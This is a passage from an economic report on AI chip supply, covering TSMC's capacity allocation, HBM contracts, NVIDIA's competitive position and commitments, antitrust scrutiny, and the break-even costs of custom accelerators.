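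Packaging lines are quicker to expand than fabs. Chen reports that the machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, while a new fab takes years to build. But packaging is not the only constraint. If it were, the shortage might already be over. In January 2026 TSMC's managers named wafers as the main bottleneck for AI, according to *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a record of the earnings call from the Taiwanese investment site StatementDog. By July TSMC was also short of testing machines, and even of the older types of chip that manage a data centre's power.

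*TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes orders moving to other foundries, to packaging and testing firms, and to factories outside Taiwan. Asked about Intel's competing EMIB packaging, Wei said he welcomed it. TSMC has a commercial reason to do so, because packaging brought in only a little over 10% of its revenue in 2025. When Intel packages a processor that TSMC has made, TSMC loses the small packaging sale but still makes the much larger sale of the processor, which a packaging shortage might have delayed.

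### How TSMC decides who gets capacity

TSMC publishes no rules for dividing its capacity, but its managers' remarks and its customers' behaviour show roughly what counts.

Planning starts with customers' forecasts. Wei says it takes more than five years to develop a process and a product and bring them to high volume, so customers share their plans for several generations of chips. Even honest customers tend to ask for too much. Wei told analysts that he believed every customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if five designers each expect to win 30% of a market, together they will ask for enough wafers to supply 150% of it.

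TSMC therefore checks the forecasts by talking to the cloud companies that will buy the accelerators and looking at whether the data centres and racks for them are being built. It does this to avoid making chips that end up in a warehouse. The checks also favour established designers such as NVIDIA and Broadcom, which can point to building sites where customers will install their chips, over start-ups that have yet to sign a large customer and can offer only their own forecasts.

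A chip designer's forecast is more believable when the designer commits money to it. During the 2021 shortage, TSMC took deposits from customers that wanted to secure capacity, and NVIDIA now backs its forecasts with deposits and binding orders on a very large scale. A deposit moves part of the risk from the foundry to the designer, since TSMC can build for the order knowing that it will lose less if the forecast is wrong.

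A customer can also earn good treatment from TSMC by using a new process early. Apple has usually gone first, and in 2023 it took nearly all of TSMC's early 3nm output. Phone chips suit a new process because they are small. Suppose the process has 0.3 defects per square centimetre. In a simple model of random defects, 74% of one-square-centimetre dies would be flawless, but only 9% of eight-square-centimetre dies. Apple's orders pay for the months TSMC's engineers spend reducing the defect rate, and NVIDIA can then use the process for its much larger dies. AMD's smaller dies help it adopt a new process sooner than NVIDIA.

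An accelerator is of little use without an ordinary processor to direct it, and TSMC makes both. Wei said TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of processors, GPUs and custom accelerators.

### Who gets how much

TSMC does not disclose each customer's share. Its 2024 accounts list two customers, which analysts take to be Apple and NVIDIA, with about 22% and 12% of revenue. The most detailed estimates for CoWoS come from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which in mid-2025, now well over a year ago, forecast each company's demand for 2026.

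More recent reports give only the direction of change. Supply-chain sources said in September that NVIDIA and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had obtained more 3nm capacity after taping out more designs (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Morgan Stanley now expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 and NVIDIA's share to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

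| Company | Share of 2026 CoWoS demand, forecast in mid-2025 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | about 60% | Share likely to fall in 2027 |
| Broadcom, largely for Google | about 15% | |
| AMD | about 11% | Use likely to rise in 2027 |
| Amazon, through Alchip and Marvell | up to about 10%, as Marvell also has other customers | More 3nm wafers in 2026 |
| Apple | very little | Still among the largest buyers of advanced wafers |

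If these shares are about right, CoWoS buyers have a concentration index of around 4,000, which makes them almost as concentrated as HBM sellers. NVIDIA could lose share without getting fewer chips. If total capacity grew by half while NVIDIA's share fell from 60% to 50%, it would get 25% more wafers.

TSMC's business has moved far towards AI. High-performance computing, the category that includes accelerators, made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21%, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. When an analyst asked whether TSMC was relying on too few customers, Wei replied that AI had many new players and that some were growing very fast. He may well be right, but the later reports all name large companies.

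### How designers buy memory

Ordinary DRAM is nearly interchangeable, and buyers have traditionally renegotiated its price every month or quarter. But HBM suppliers and accelerator designers usually agree on price and volume about a year ahead. In December 2025, Micron announced that it had settled the terms for all the HBM it would make in 2026. A designer that finished a chip in spring 2026 could have bought HBM from Micron only if another customer gave some up or Micron made more than planned.

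Signing early is difficult for a newcomer because the memory has to pass tests in the designer's own package. Even a stack that meets the industry standard can overheat or fail to keep up with the processor, so the designer and the memory maker need working samples before they can be confident of a large order. The tests are also a risk for the supplier. Samsung's twelve-layer HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, reportedly took well over a year to pass NVIDIA's tests, and Samsung lost much of its market share to SK Hynix in the meantime.

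HBM also competes with ordinary memory for factory space. Micron says a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. A memory maker that could sell ordinary DRAM for $10 a gigabyte would therefore want at least $30 a gigabyte for HBM, before counting the cost of stacking it. As data centres bought up supply, the price of ordinary memory rose so far that Wei joked in July that he was jealous of one memory company's 86% gross margin. At such prices, a memory maker has little reason to switch more production to HBM unless accelerator designers pay much more for it.

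Suppliers have used the shortage to get longer commitments. AsiaAI.FYI relays a Taiwanese report that Samsung has committed 70% of its memory capacity until 2031. If that is right, much of Samsung's output will already be sold when a company that starts designing an accelerator today has its chip ready. Buyers with these contracts may also owe money for memory they no longer need if demand falls or their chips are late.

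### Why TSMC has not raised prices until the shortage clears

TSMC has raised prices, but not nearly enough to end the shortage by driving away the extra buyers. Press reports in late 2025 put its increases for advanced processes at 3 to 10% for the following year. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a TrendForce report, unconfirmed by TSMC, of a larger increase for packaging.

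Even a 20% rise in the price of packaging would hardly reduce demand. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. Epoch AI estimates that packaging accounts for $1,100 of the roughly $6,400 it costs to make NVIDIA's B200. A 20% rise would therefore add $220, or about 3%, to the production cost of a chip that sells for around $32,000.

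TSMC would have to charge far more for its most advanced wafers to bring demand down to supply. On the July call, an analyst suggested that demand for them was 30 to 50% above supply, and Wei said only that the gap was very big. If demand is 40% above supply, and orders for accelerators fall by 1.5% for every 1% rise in their price, the price of a B200 would have to rise by about 19%, or $6,100, to remove the excess. The processor dies in a B200 cost under $960, so TSMC would have to charge about seven times as much for them, even if NVIDIA passed on the whole increase. NVIDIA could also absorb the increase, since its gross profit on each chip is about $25,000, and then orders would not fall at all.

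A designer whose accelerator sold for $10,000 could not absorb $6,100. Phone makers, which use the same processes, would be in even more trouble. Wei says TSMC holds prices down because a sudden rise of four or five times would drive customers out of business, and because it wants them to trust it. Auctioning wafers would probably give NVIDIA an even larger share than it has now. TSMC's restraint on price therefore gives smaller designers some protection, although they still have to compete for an allocation against customers with larger and more believable orders.

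TSMC also has a selfish reason for restraint. If it exploited designers that cannot easily move their current chips to another manufacturer, they would have a strong reason to have their next ones made by Samsung or Intel. Memory makers have less to lose by charging as much as they can, because buyers of standard memory can switch suppliers quickly and will do so over price in the next slump anyway.

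TSMC's restraint has not been expensive either. Its gross margin was 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). The margin had risen to 67.7% by the second quarter of 2026, and TSMC attributed the latest part of that rise to lower costs and fuller fabs. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported that the margin then slipped to 66.4% because TSMC had begun shipping more chips made on its costly new 2nm process.

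TSMC could also end the shortage by building more. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, up from the $52 billion to $56 billion it announced in January, and analysts expect $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. *台积电法说会*, 张's account of the October earnings call, reports that nearly 25 construction projects are under way. Both years would set records in dollars, but the 2026 budget is only about 35% of TSMC's expected revenue of $176 billion, compared with more than half in 2021. TSMC could afford to build faster, but Wei admits that he does not know whether demand will dip before 2030, and a dip could leave new fabs idle.

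### Market power, or a reward for scale and risk?

There is strong evidence that TSMC has market power, meaning that it can keep prices well above its costs without losing its customers. In the second quarter of 2026, it kept 60% of its revenue as operating profit, after depreciation and research costs. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who thought that by October the company was asserting its bargaining power more openly. The advantage is also likely to last. Wei estimates that a new process now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume, so a competitor that began today would not offer large quantities before the early 2030s.

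The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research group that is generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, attributes TSMC's position to scale and risk. Much of this explanation is sound. TSMC's high volumes improve its yields, and it has to commit tens of billions of dollars years before it knows what customers will buy. Such investments can fail, as they have at Intel and Samsung. Few investors would risk funding a foundry that might fail if they could expect only modest profits from one that succeeded.

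A market can become concentrated because the most efficient firm wins customers, as Shapiro and other economists cited by Akimitsu warn. Akimitsu replies that a high concentration index for packaging or HBM still reveals a real bottleneck, because accelerator designers have no substitute for either. That seems right, but the index is a poor guide to what a seller can charge. HBM's index is about half that of CoWoS packaging, yet a memory maker recently earned a much higher gross margin than TSMC, though mostly on ordinary memory.

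If TSMC's profits in good years mainly make up for losses in bad ones, those losses should appear in a slump. In 2023 its revenue fell by about 9% in dollars, but its gross margin was still 54%. That slump was mild, and a collapse in AI spending could be far worse for a company with 25 projects under construction. Still, it suggests that TSMC's risk has lately been smaller than its profits would imply. TSMC got ahead through scale and good engineering, and it can now keep so much of the benefit because it has no close competitor.

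TSMC does not seem to be using its position to shut out rivals in packaging. It could refuse to release wafers to Intel or to outside packaging firms, but it has welcomed their help. Its power is more evident in how long customers wait and in the terms it can ask for.

### Taiwan, and what the Arizona plants change

When an input is cheap compared with the finished product, losing the supply is much more dangerous than paying more for it. Akimitsu makes this argument about gallium, a metal that chipmakers use in tiny amounts and that China almost entirely controls, but it also applies to TSMC's wafers. Buyers of a $32,000 accelerator would hardly notice if its dies cost twice as much, but the accelerator can't be made without them.

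Earthquakes have so far done little lasting harm to TSMC's fabs. TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours of a strong earthquake in April 2024. In January 2026, its managers put Taiwan's power supply first among their concerns. The island imports nearly all its fuel and keeps only about 11 days' worth of natural gas in reserve. A Chinese blockade could therefore stop the fabs without damaging them, and an invasion would endanger the machines and the engineers who run them. No other foundry could quickly take over designs laid out for TSMC's processes.

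TSMC is responding by building abroad, mainly in Arizona, where its planned investment reached $265 billion in July 2026. The plans include several fabs for 2nm and later processes, as well as packaging plants. In October TSMC brought forward volume production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027, and Wei confirmed that it was also looking at sites in Texas. In 2025 the company predicted that Arizona would eventually hold about 30% of its capacity at 2nm and below.

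Most of the new capacity will still be in Taiwan. TSMC plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years and five or six abroad, so about 70% of the new sites will face the same dangers as the existing ones. Building abroad also costs more, and TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. At 2026 revenue, the initial reduction would be $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion a year, which TSMC and its customers pay partly to reduce their exposure to the dangers in Taiwan.

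For now, TSMC's Arizona plants only partly protect American designers against a crisis in Taiwan. Until the American packaging plants open, a wafer made in Arizona may still have to go to Taiwan to become an accelerator, and SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM in South Korea. If the packaging plants open on schedule, American designers could keep some production going through a crisis, provided that memory and spare parts still arrived. The largest customers would probably get most of it, since TSMC is building in Arizona to meet the demand of its "leading US customers". The new plants make a total loss of supply less likely, but they don't give designers an alternative to TSMC.

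## Nvidia: how a company without factories came to lead

NVIDIA is now one of TSMC's two largest customers, but it had to start with another manufacturer. Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded the company in April 1993 to design graphics chips for personal computers. In the 2007 conversation at the Computer History Museum, Huang said that no foundry was available to NVIDIA in 1993 and that TSMC did not return his early call. SGS-Thomson, a European integrated manufacturer, made NVIDIA's first chip, which came out in 1995. It sold badly because it drew objects from curved surfaces, while Microsoft's graphics software used triangles. NVIDIA laid off more than half its staff. Its next product, the RIVA 128, came out in 1997, used triangles and sold a million units in about four months.

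### Growing on rented capacity

Huang met Morris Chang in 1997, when NVIDIA had about 100 employees and, as Huang remembered it, $27 million in revenue. NVIDIA began working with TSMC the next year and grew about fivefold. Its accounts show revenue of $29 million for 1997 and $158 million for the year to January 1999.

A leading fab cost more than $1 billion by then, several times NVIDIA's revenue even after that jump, and took about two years to build. Graphics chips went out of date much faster, and NVIDIA ran three design teams in parallel to release a new chip every six months. At a foundry, it had to pay only for wafers that it would sell as chips a few months later. If a designer spent $10 million on wafers, sold the chips for $15 million after three months, and kept spending all the proceeds on more wafers, it would have $10 million × 1.5⁴, or about $51 million, after four rounds.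 Wages and other costs would slow this growth, but a company that had to finish a fab before each expansion could not grow this way.

When NVIDIA was a very small customer, TSMC had to trust its forecasts. Chang visited repeatedly, asked Huang to explain again why his chips would get bigger every year, and wrote down how many wafers Huang needed. By 2007 NVIDIA had annual revenue of about $5 billion and had bought more than $6 billion of wafers in ten years. Huang said a lack of capacity had held back NVIDIA's growth "maybe five times".

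NVIDIA's competitors also rented manufacturing capacity, so renting it does not explain why NVIDIA beat them. 3dfx, the early leader in 3D graphics for PCs, owned no fab and used TSMC, as NVIDIA did. 3dfx bought a graphics card maker in 1999, which turned the other card makers from customers into competitors. At the end of 2000, it agreed to sell its main assets to NVIDIA.

### One good chip is not enough

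NVIDIA spent $7.1 billion, or 7.4% of its revenue, on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, according to its accounts. A competitor with a tenth of NVIDIA's revenue would have to spend nearly three-quarters of its own to match that sum. Much of the increase over the previous year came from computing infrastructure, on which research spending rose 127%, while spending on researchers' pay rose 30%.

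A competitor whose chip equalled Rubin would therefore still need a successor ready about a year later, and another after that. Buyers care about this because they plan data centres years ahead and write software they hope to reuse. Intel had repeatedly dropped accelerator lines, which gave buyers a reason to avoid Gaudi.

Chip design is probably the part of NVIDIA's lead that competitors can match most easily. AMD's MI300X had more than twice the memory of NVIDIA's H100 and could in theory do more arithmetic per second, but it took only a small share of the market.

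### CUDA

In the early 2000s, researchers who wanted to use a graphics chip for scientific work had to write their calculations as drawing instructions. Ian Buck, a doctoral student at Stanford, developed a programming language that removed this need, then joined NVIDIA and led the work on CUDA, which NVIDIA announced in 2006. A CUDA programmer writes a short function, called a kernel, and the GPU runs thousands of copies of it at once on different data. To add two lists of a million numbers, the programmer writes the instruction for adding one pair and asks for a million copies.

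NVIDIA built CUDA support into its cheap gaming cards as well as its expensive products. This raised the cost of every card and brought in little extra revenue for years, but it let any student with a gaming PC learn CUDA. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition program, on two gaming cards and won a major contest by a wide margin. Two years later NVIDIA released a library of ready-made kernels for neural networks.

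Few AI developers write CUDA code themselves today. Most use PyTorch, a free programming framework that can run on several companies' chips. The difficulty for competitors is in the kernels that PyTorch calls. Programmers have to tune each kernel to the memory sizes and timing of a particular chip, and a badly tuned one can waste most of the chip's speed. Researchers also tend to write kernels for new techniques on NVIDIA hardware first, because that is what they have.

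The analysis firm SemiAnalysis measured the effect in December 2024 by running the same kind of calculation on both companies' chips.

| | Advertised speed (trillion operations a second) | Measured speed | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | about 720 | 73% |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | about 620 | 47% |

AMD's chip was 14% slower than Nvidia's, even though its advertised speed was about a third higher. The testers found many bugs in AMD's software, but software may not explain the whole gap because advertised speeds are theoretical maximums. AMD has since improved its software, so the gap is probably smaller now.

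CUDA protects NVIDIA's sales to small buyers more than its sales to large ones. Suppose it costs $50 million in engineers' time to adapt a company's software to another chip. For a buyer of 100,000 accelerators at $32,000 each, that adds less than 2% to a bill of $3.2 billion. For a buyer of 100 accelerators, it is more than 15 times the price of the hardware. A competitor with an equally good chip can therefore sell to a few very large customers fairly soon, but would lack the software to sell to thousands of small ones. AI coding tools should make adaptation cheaper, since a computer can check automatically whether a new kernel is correct and fast. NVIDIA's licence forbids one shortcut, reverse-engineering the output of its CUDA tools to translate it for other chips.

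Small users often rent GPUs from specialised cloud companies. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports sales of $40.3 billion to AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises in the quarter to July 2026, or 45% of data-centre revenue. These sales grew 138% in a year, compared with 102% for sales to the largest cloud companies, which are the buyers best able to adapt their software or design their own chips.

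### Networks and racks

Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, which have to exchange results after each step. Suppose each step takes 100 milliseconds, 80 for calculation and 20 for communication. With an equally fast chip but a network half as fast, a competitor would need 120 milliseconds, so its customers would have to buy about 20% more chips to do the same work in the same time. In practice, engineers reduce the delay by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time.

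NVIDIA introduced its own link between GPUs in 2016 and bought Mellanox, an Israeli-American maker of network equipment, for about $7 billion in 2020. In the three months to October 2025, NVIDIA's networking business brought in $8.2 billion, more than Mellanox had cost.

Blackwood (2026) argues in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that buyers now also weigh network speed, memory, power, cooling and software, because an installation pays off only if the whole system stays busy. A company with only a good chip would need switches, cables, cooling and a rack design that work together, and customers willing to test them first. AMD paid $4.9 billion for ZT Systems, a server builder, partly to get engineers who could design such systems. It planned its first rack of 72 accelerators for the second half of 2026, nearly two years after NVIDIA's first. Unlike CUDA, the need for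 a complete system is a barrier even for the largest buyers, although the biggest cloud companies can design much of a rack themselves.

### Reserved supply and borrowed credit

NVIDIA's accounts show how much money now stands behind its orders.

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $57.0 billion (October 2025) | $115.8 billion (October 2026) |
| Data-centre revenue in the quarter | $51.2 billion (October 2025) | $107.6 billion (October 2026) |
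| Gross margin | 73.4% (October 2025) | 74.8% (October 2026) |
| Quarterly net income | $31.9 billion (October 2025) | $65.3 billion (October 2026) |
| Inventory | $21.4 billion (January 2026) | $31.6 billion (July 2026) |
| Supply and capacity commitments | $119 billion (April 2026) | $279 billion (July 2026) |

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter. But the forecast quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%.

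NVIDIA attributed most of the jump in commitments between April and July to memory. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports a further rise to $390 billion by November, apparently on the same measure, and puts all commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The goods NVIDIA sold in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion, so $390 billion would cover more than three years of purchases at that rate.

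Most of this is a commitment to buy, not cash already paid. As of January 2024, NVIDIA had prepaid suppliers $5.0 billion and had commitments of $16.1 billion. In July 2026, its short-term prepaid expenses and other minor current assets came to only $3.4 billion, though longer-term deposits would appear elsewhere in the accounts. NVIDIA also received $15.6 billion in advances from its customers in the first half of the fiscal year.

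NVIDIA is also stocking up on parts. *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that raw materials and unfinished goods made up 78% of inventory in July, up from 42% a year earlier. NVIDIA was paying for scarce memory several quarters before its own price increases would take effect. A competitor with an equally good chip would lack both the parts and the profits to buy them so early.

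NVIDIA has also started to use its credit to help customers. In August 2026 it guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at a planned data-centre campus in Ohio. In return, the site will use only NVIDIA equipment, with limited exceptions. NVIDIA expects each generation of hardware there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. It has also committed $36 billion to renting computing capacity from smaller cloud companies that buy its systems, if they cannot rent that capacity to others on better terms. Its equity investments, many of them in AI companies, stood at $99 billion in July. A lender would not need such guarantees to finance a data centre for Microsoft, but many AI companies cannot borrow enough on their own to meet demand. A competitor might have to help finance their data centres to win their orders.

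### How large NVIDIA's share is

Estimates of NVIDIA's market share range from about 60% to well over 90%, mostly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | NVIDIA's share |
|---|---|
| Revenue from merchant data-centre accelerators in 2025, comparing only NVIDIA and AMD | about 95% |
| Data-centre chip and networking revenue in 2025, adding Broadcom's AI sales | nearly 90% |
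| Computing power of AI chips from the main designers, including chips they use themselves | over 60% |
| Demand for CoWoS packaging in 2026, as forecast in mid-2025 | about 60% |

The revenue shares are rough calculations from company accounts and analysts' figures for AMD. NVIDIA had data-centre revenue of about $194 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in January 2026. Broadcom had about $20 billion from AI products, and AMD had about $7 billion from accelerators. Including Marvell and smaller sellers would lower NVIDIA's share a little. Epoch AI's estimate for computing power, published in early 2026, is the best guide to how much of the world's AI runs on NVIDIA's chips.

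NVIDIA's share of revenue is higher than its share of computing power because it charges about five times what a chip costs to make, while Google pays Broadcom a much smaller mark-up. Suppose NVIDIA sells a chip for $32,000 and a cloud company gets its own equally powerful chip for $10,000. NVIDIA then supplies half the computing power but receives 76% of the spending. Competition from custom chips is therefore stronger than it appears from NVIDIA's share of revenue, though a company that cannot design its own chip still has very little choice.

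### Do the commitments shut rivals out?

Economists have long studied how a firm can weaken competitors by making their inputs scarcer or more expensive. Applying this argument to NVIDIA requires several premises to be true at once, and some are stronger than others.

Competitors must need the same inputs and have no good substitutes. This is largely true of TSMC's advanced wafers and of HBM, but somewhat less true of packaging now that Intel offers an alternative.

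Supply must also be slow to expand, or suppliers would make more. This condition holds for 2027, because a fab takes years to build. It is much less certain for the year to January 2029, because new factories should be open by then. That year, $88 billion of the commitments NVIDIA had in July fall due.

NVIDIA's reservations shut out efficient competitors only if they leave too little supply for them. Its share of CoWoS leaves about 40% for everyone else, which is enough for Google, Amazon and AMD to sell or use large numbers of chips. Memory is a greater concern. If three-quarters of the $160 billion in reservations that NVIDIA added between April and July was for memory, and suppliers deliver it evenly until January 2029, NVIDIA will receive about $48 billion of memory a year from those reservations. Micron forecast in December 2025 that the entire HBM market would be worth about $100 billion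 in 2028. This comparison suggests that NVIDIA's share of HBM is very large, but it doesn't give the exact share, because memory prices have risen since the forecast and NVIDIA also buys other kinds of memory.

The evidence is against the stronger accusation that NVIDIA has reserved more than it needs. Fortune (2026) reported that in August NVIDIA forecast growth of 70% for the fiscal year that begins in February 2027, and that its managers described its "entire supply chain" as challenged. That growth would bring the year's revenue to about $720 billion. At a gross margin of 75%, NVIDIA's goods would cost it roughly $240 billion from August 2026 to January 2028. In July, its commitments for the same period came to $179 billion, about three-quarters of that amount. But if NVIDIA is too optimistic about demand, it is tying up capacity that others could have used.

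Finally, the reservations must harm buyers through higher prices or fewer choices. NVIDIA's gross margin was already 75% in the fiscal year to January 2025, when its commitments were less than a tenth of today's. Something else, most likely its chips and software, let it charge so much.

NVIDIA's best defence is that its orders pay for capacity that would not otherwise exist. In November 2026 NVIDIA announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of package substrates, would expand the capacity it dedicates to NVIDIA by more than 3.5 times. Kinsus plans to start production in the second half of 2027 and reach the full increase about a year later. Amkor and SPIL are adding packaging capacity under other agreements.

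A new factory line that serves only NVIDIA takes no existing capacity away from AMD, and it may free some if NVIDIA moves orders to the new line. But the line competes for the same machines, engineers and materials as lines that could have served other customers. The defence that such a line does not harm rivals is therefore strong only where these are plentiful.

The other part of the defence is that NVIDIA takes the loss if demand falls. It did so in the quarter to April 2025, when it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase obligations after the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip to China. If it could use only half of $390 billion in supplies, it could owe $195 billion for goods it did not need, three times its net income in the October quarter. Suppliers would share some of the loss, because NVIDIA can cancel or change certain agreements before it places firm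 orders. GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* warns that the strategy also exposes NVIDIA to its customers' finances. A slump in AI spending could leave it with unwanted memory and unpaid leases at the same time.

On balance, NVIDIA's commitments make entry harder for the next year or two, though it does not appear to have made them for that purpose. Google or Amazon could sign similar contracts, but a start-up could not, no matter how good its chip. The exclusive terms at the Ohio campus are more worrying than the size of the supply orders, because they shut out even competitors that have chips to deliver. But those terms cover only one site, and OpenAI has also agreed to buy AMD's accelerators for other sites.

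### What competition authorities have done

American law makes it difficult to win a case based on the size of NVIDIA's orders alone. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of buying up logs at inflated prices to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court ruled that the sawmill had to show that the high bids led its competitor to sell its own products below cost, and that the competitor would probably recover the losses later. NVIDIA sells its products for about four times what they cost. Courts would apply different tests to a case about exclusive contracts or penalties for disloyal customers, which are the practices regulators have mostly asked about.

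The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2021 to stop NVIDIA from buying Arm, whose processor designs many of NVIDIA's competitors license. British and European authorities had also opened detailed investigations, and NVIDIA gave up the $40 billion deal two months later. In 2024 the press reported that the Justice Department was examining whether NVIDIA made it harder for customers to switch suppliers or penalised those that bought other companies' chips. NVIDIA denied a report that it had received a subpoena and said it won on merit. The FTC cleared NVIDIA's $5 billion investment in Intel in December 2025.

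The European Commission approved NVIDIA's purchase of Mellanox in 2019 and, in December 2024, its purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides GPUs among users. In the Run:ai decision, the Commission found that NVIDIA was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs, but that customers would still have other software to choose from. Around the same time, Reuters reported that Commission officials were asking companies whether NVIDIA tied sales of GPUs to sales of network equipment.

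France's competition authority raided NVIDIA's local offices in September 2023, according to press reports. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, it raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about NVIDIA's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. In July, the authority's president said NVIDIA might face formal charges.

China approved the Mellanox purchase in 2020 on condition that NVIDIA keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not force them to buy the two companies' products together. China's market regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that NVIDIA had broken the antimonopoly law. It gave few details. Both announcements came during trade disputes with the United States, whose export controls had stopped NVIDIA from selling its best chips in China. In November 2025 the White House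 said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies.

In its accounts for July 2026, NVIDIA mentions government inquiries only in general terms and says it expects no material effect from them. The lawsuits it describes in detail were brought by shareholders, and none is about competition.

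## Google, Amazon and other buyers that design their own chips

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sells its B200 for about five times what it costs to make. A company that buys hundreds of thousands of accelerators could therefore save billions of dollars by designing its own chip to do the same work. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI now design chips for their own use, known in the industry as custom chips.

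Besides price, *Fabless IDMs Redefine The Leading Edge*, a Semiconductor Engineering article from Pat Gelsinger's time at Intel, gives specificity, supply and secrecy as motives for designing chips in-house. A company can leave out circuits that its software never uses, and it can hide its methods from competitors. The supply argument has become weaker for accelerators, because a company with its own design still has to get wafers and packaging from TSMC, though one executive quoted in the article thought that designing a chip in-house would "ensure a captive supply".

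### From the buyer's architecture to a finished chip

The buyer's engineers start from the AI models they expect to run. They decide how many multipliers the chip needs, how much memory to put beside it, how precisely it should store numbers and how many chips should work together. They usually also write the description of the main circuits.

A design-service firm, such as Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek or Alchip, then turns that description into a layout for one of TSMC's processes. It also supplies circuits that the buyer lacks. The most valuable of these send data between chips at very high speed over a few wires. Engineers need years to perfect them and have to adapt them to each new process. After tape-out, TSMC makes the chips, while the design-service firm orders the masks, wafers and packaging, arranges testing and delivers the finished product.

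The buyer normally pays a fee for the engineering and then a price for each chip. If it pays only for chips that work, the design-service firm bears the risk of poor yields and charges for it. A buyer with enough engineers can do more of the work itself, as Amazon has, and pay for less help. But a design-service firm can also offer purchasing power. Broadcom combines several customers' orders, which makes it one of the largest buyers of TSMC's CoWoS packaging.

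### What design-service firms earn

Broadcom is by far the largest of these firms. Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that Broadcom sold $16.7 billion of AI chips in the quarter to 2 August, more than three times as much as a year earlier. That figure includes networking chips. The company's net income was 44% of its total revenue, but software brought in 30% of that revenue and is more profitable than chips. Broadcom does not publish its margin on custom accelerators. Its managers warned in December 2025 that growing AI sales would lower its overall gross margin.

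Gross margins at the other firms vary widely. Marvell's was about 51% in its 2026 fiscal year, while Alchip's was around 20% in 2024. Both figures are company-wide. Marvell sells circuits and chips that it developed itself, whereas a larger part of Alchip's revenue covers the wafers it buys for customers.

The gross margin percentage also depends on which parts the firm buys and resells. Suppose a design-service firm pays $3,000 for a chip's silicon and packaging and charges $6,000, for a gross margin of 50%. If it also buys $4,000 of memory and resells it at cost, the price rises to $10,000 and the margin falls to 30%, though its gross profit is still $3,000.

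Google has been reducing its dependence on Broadcom by giving work to MediaTek and, more recently, Marvell. *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026) reports an August agreement for Google and Marvell to design chips together, along with a warrant for almost 59 million shares at $206.58 each. Marvell probably gave Google the right to buy its shares, much as AMD did with OpenAI, although Hart describes Google as the issuer. If Marvell issued the warrant, the $12.2 billion is what Google would pay for the shares and doesn't measure how many chips it will order.

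### How many chips a buyer needs

A custom chip pays off only above a certain volume. Let F be the cost of designing it, c the cost of each unit, and p the price of a merchant chip, one that any buyer can purchase. Let r be the amount of work one custom chip does divided by the amount one merchant chip does. A buyer that makes N custom chips spends F + cN. To get the same work from merchant chips, it would need rN of them and would spend rpN. The two amounts are equal when

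N = F / (rp − c)

Suppose F is $1 billion, p is $30,000 and c is $10,000. These inputs are illustrative, since no company publishes all of them. If the custom chip is as fast as the merchant chip, so that r = 1, the buyer breaks even at 50,000 chips. If it is half as fast, the buyer needs 200,000. If it is a third as fast, rp equals c and the project doesn't break even at any volume.

Software raises F because the buyer has to write and maintain the programs that NVIDIA's customers get with their chips. A slow chip also needs more servers, network connections and electricity to do the same work. If these cost $10,000 per chip for both kinds of chip, p and c each rise by $10,000.

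| | Break-even at r = 1 | Break-even at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Design cost of $1 billion | 50,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
| The same, plus $1 billion for software | 100,000 chips | 400,000 chips |
| Design cost of $1 billion, plus $10,000 per chip for servers, networks and power | 50,000 chips | never |

A cheap, slow chip is a much worse bargain than its unit cost suggests. Some chip projects also fail, and if half of them did, a company would have to expect to spend about $2 billion for each usable chip design.

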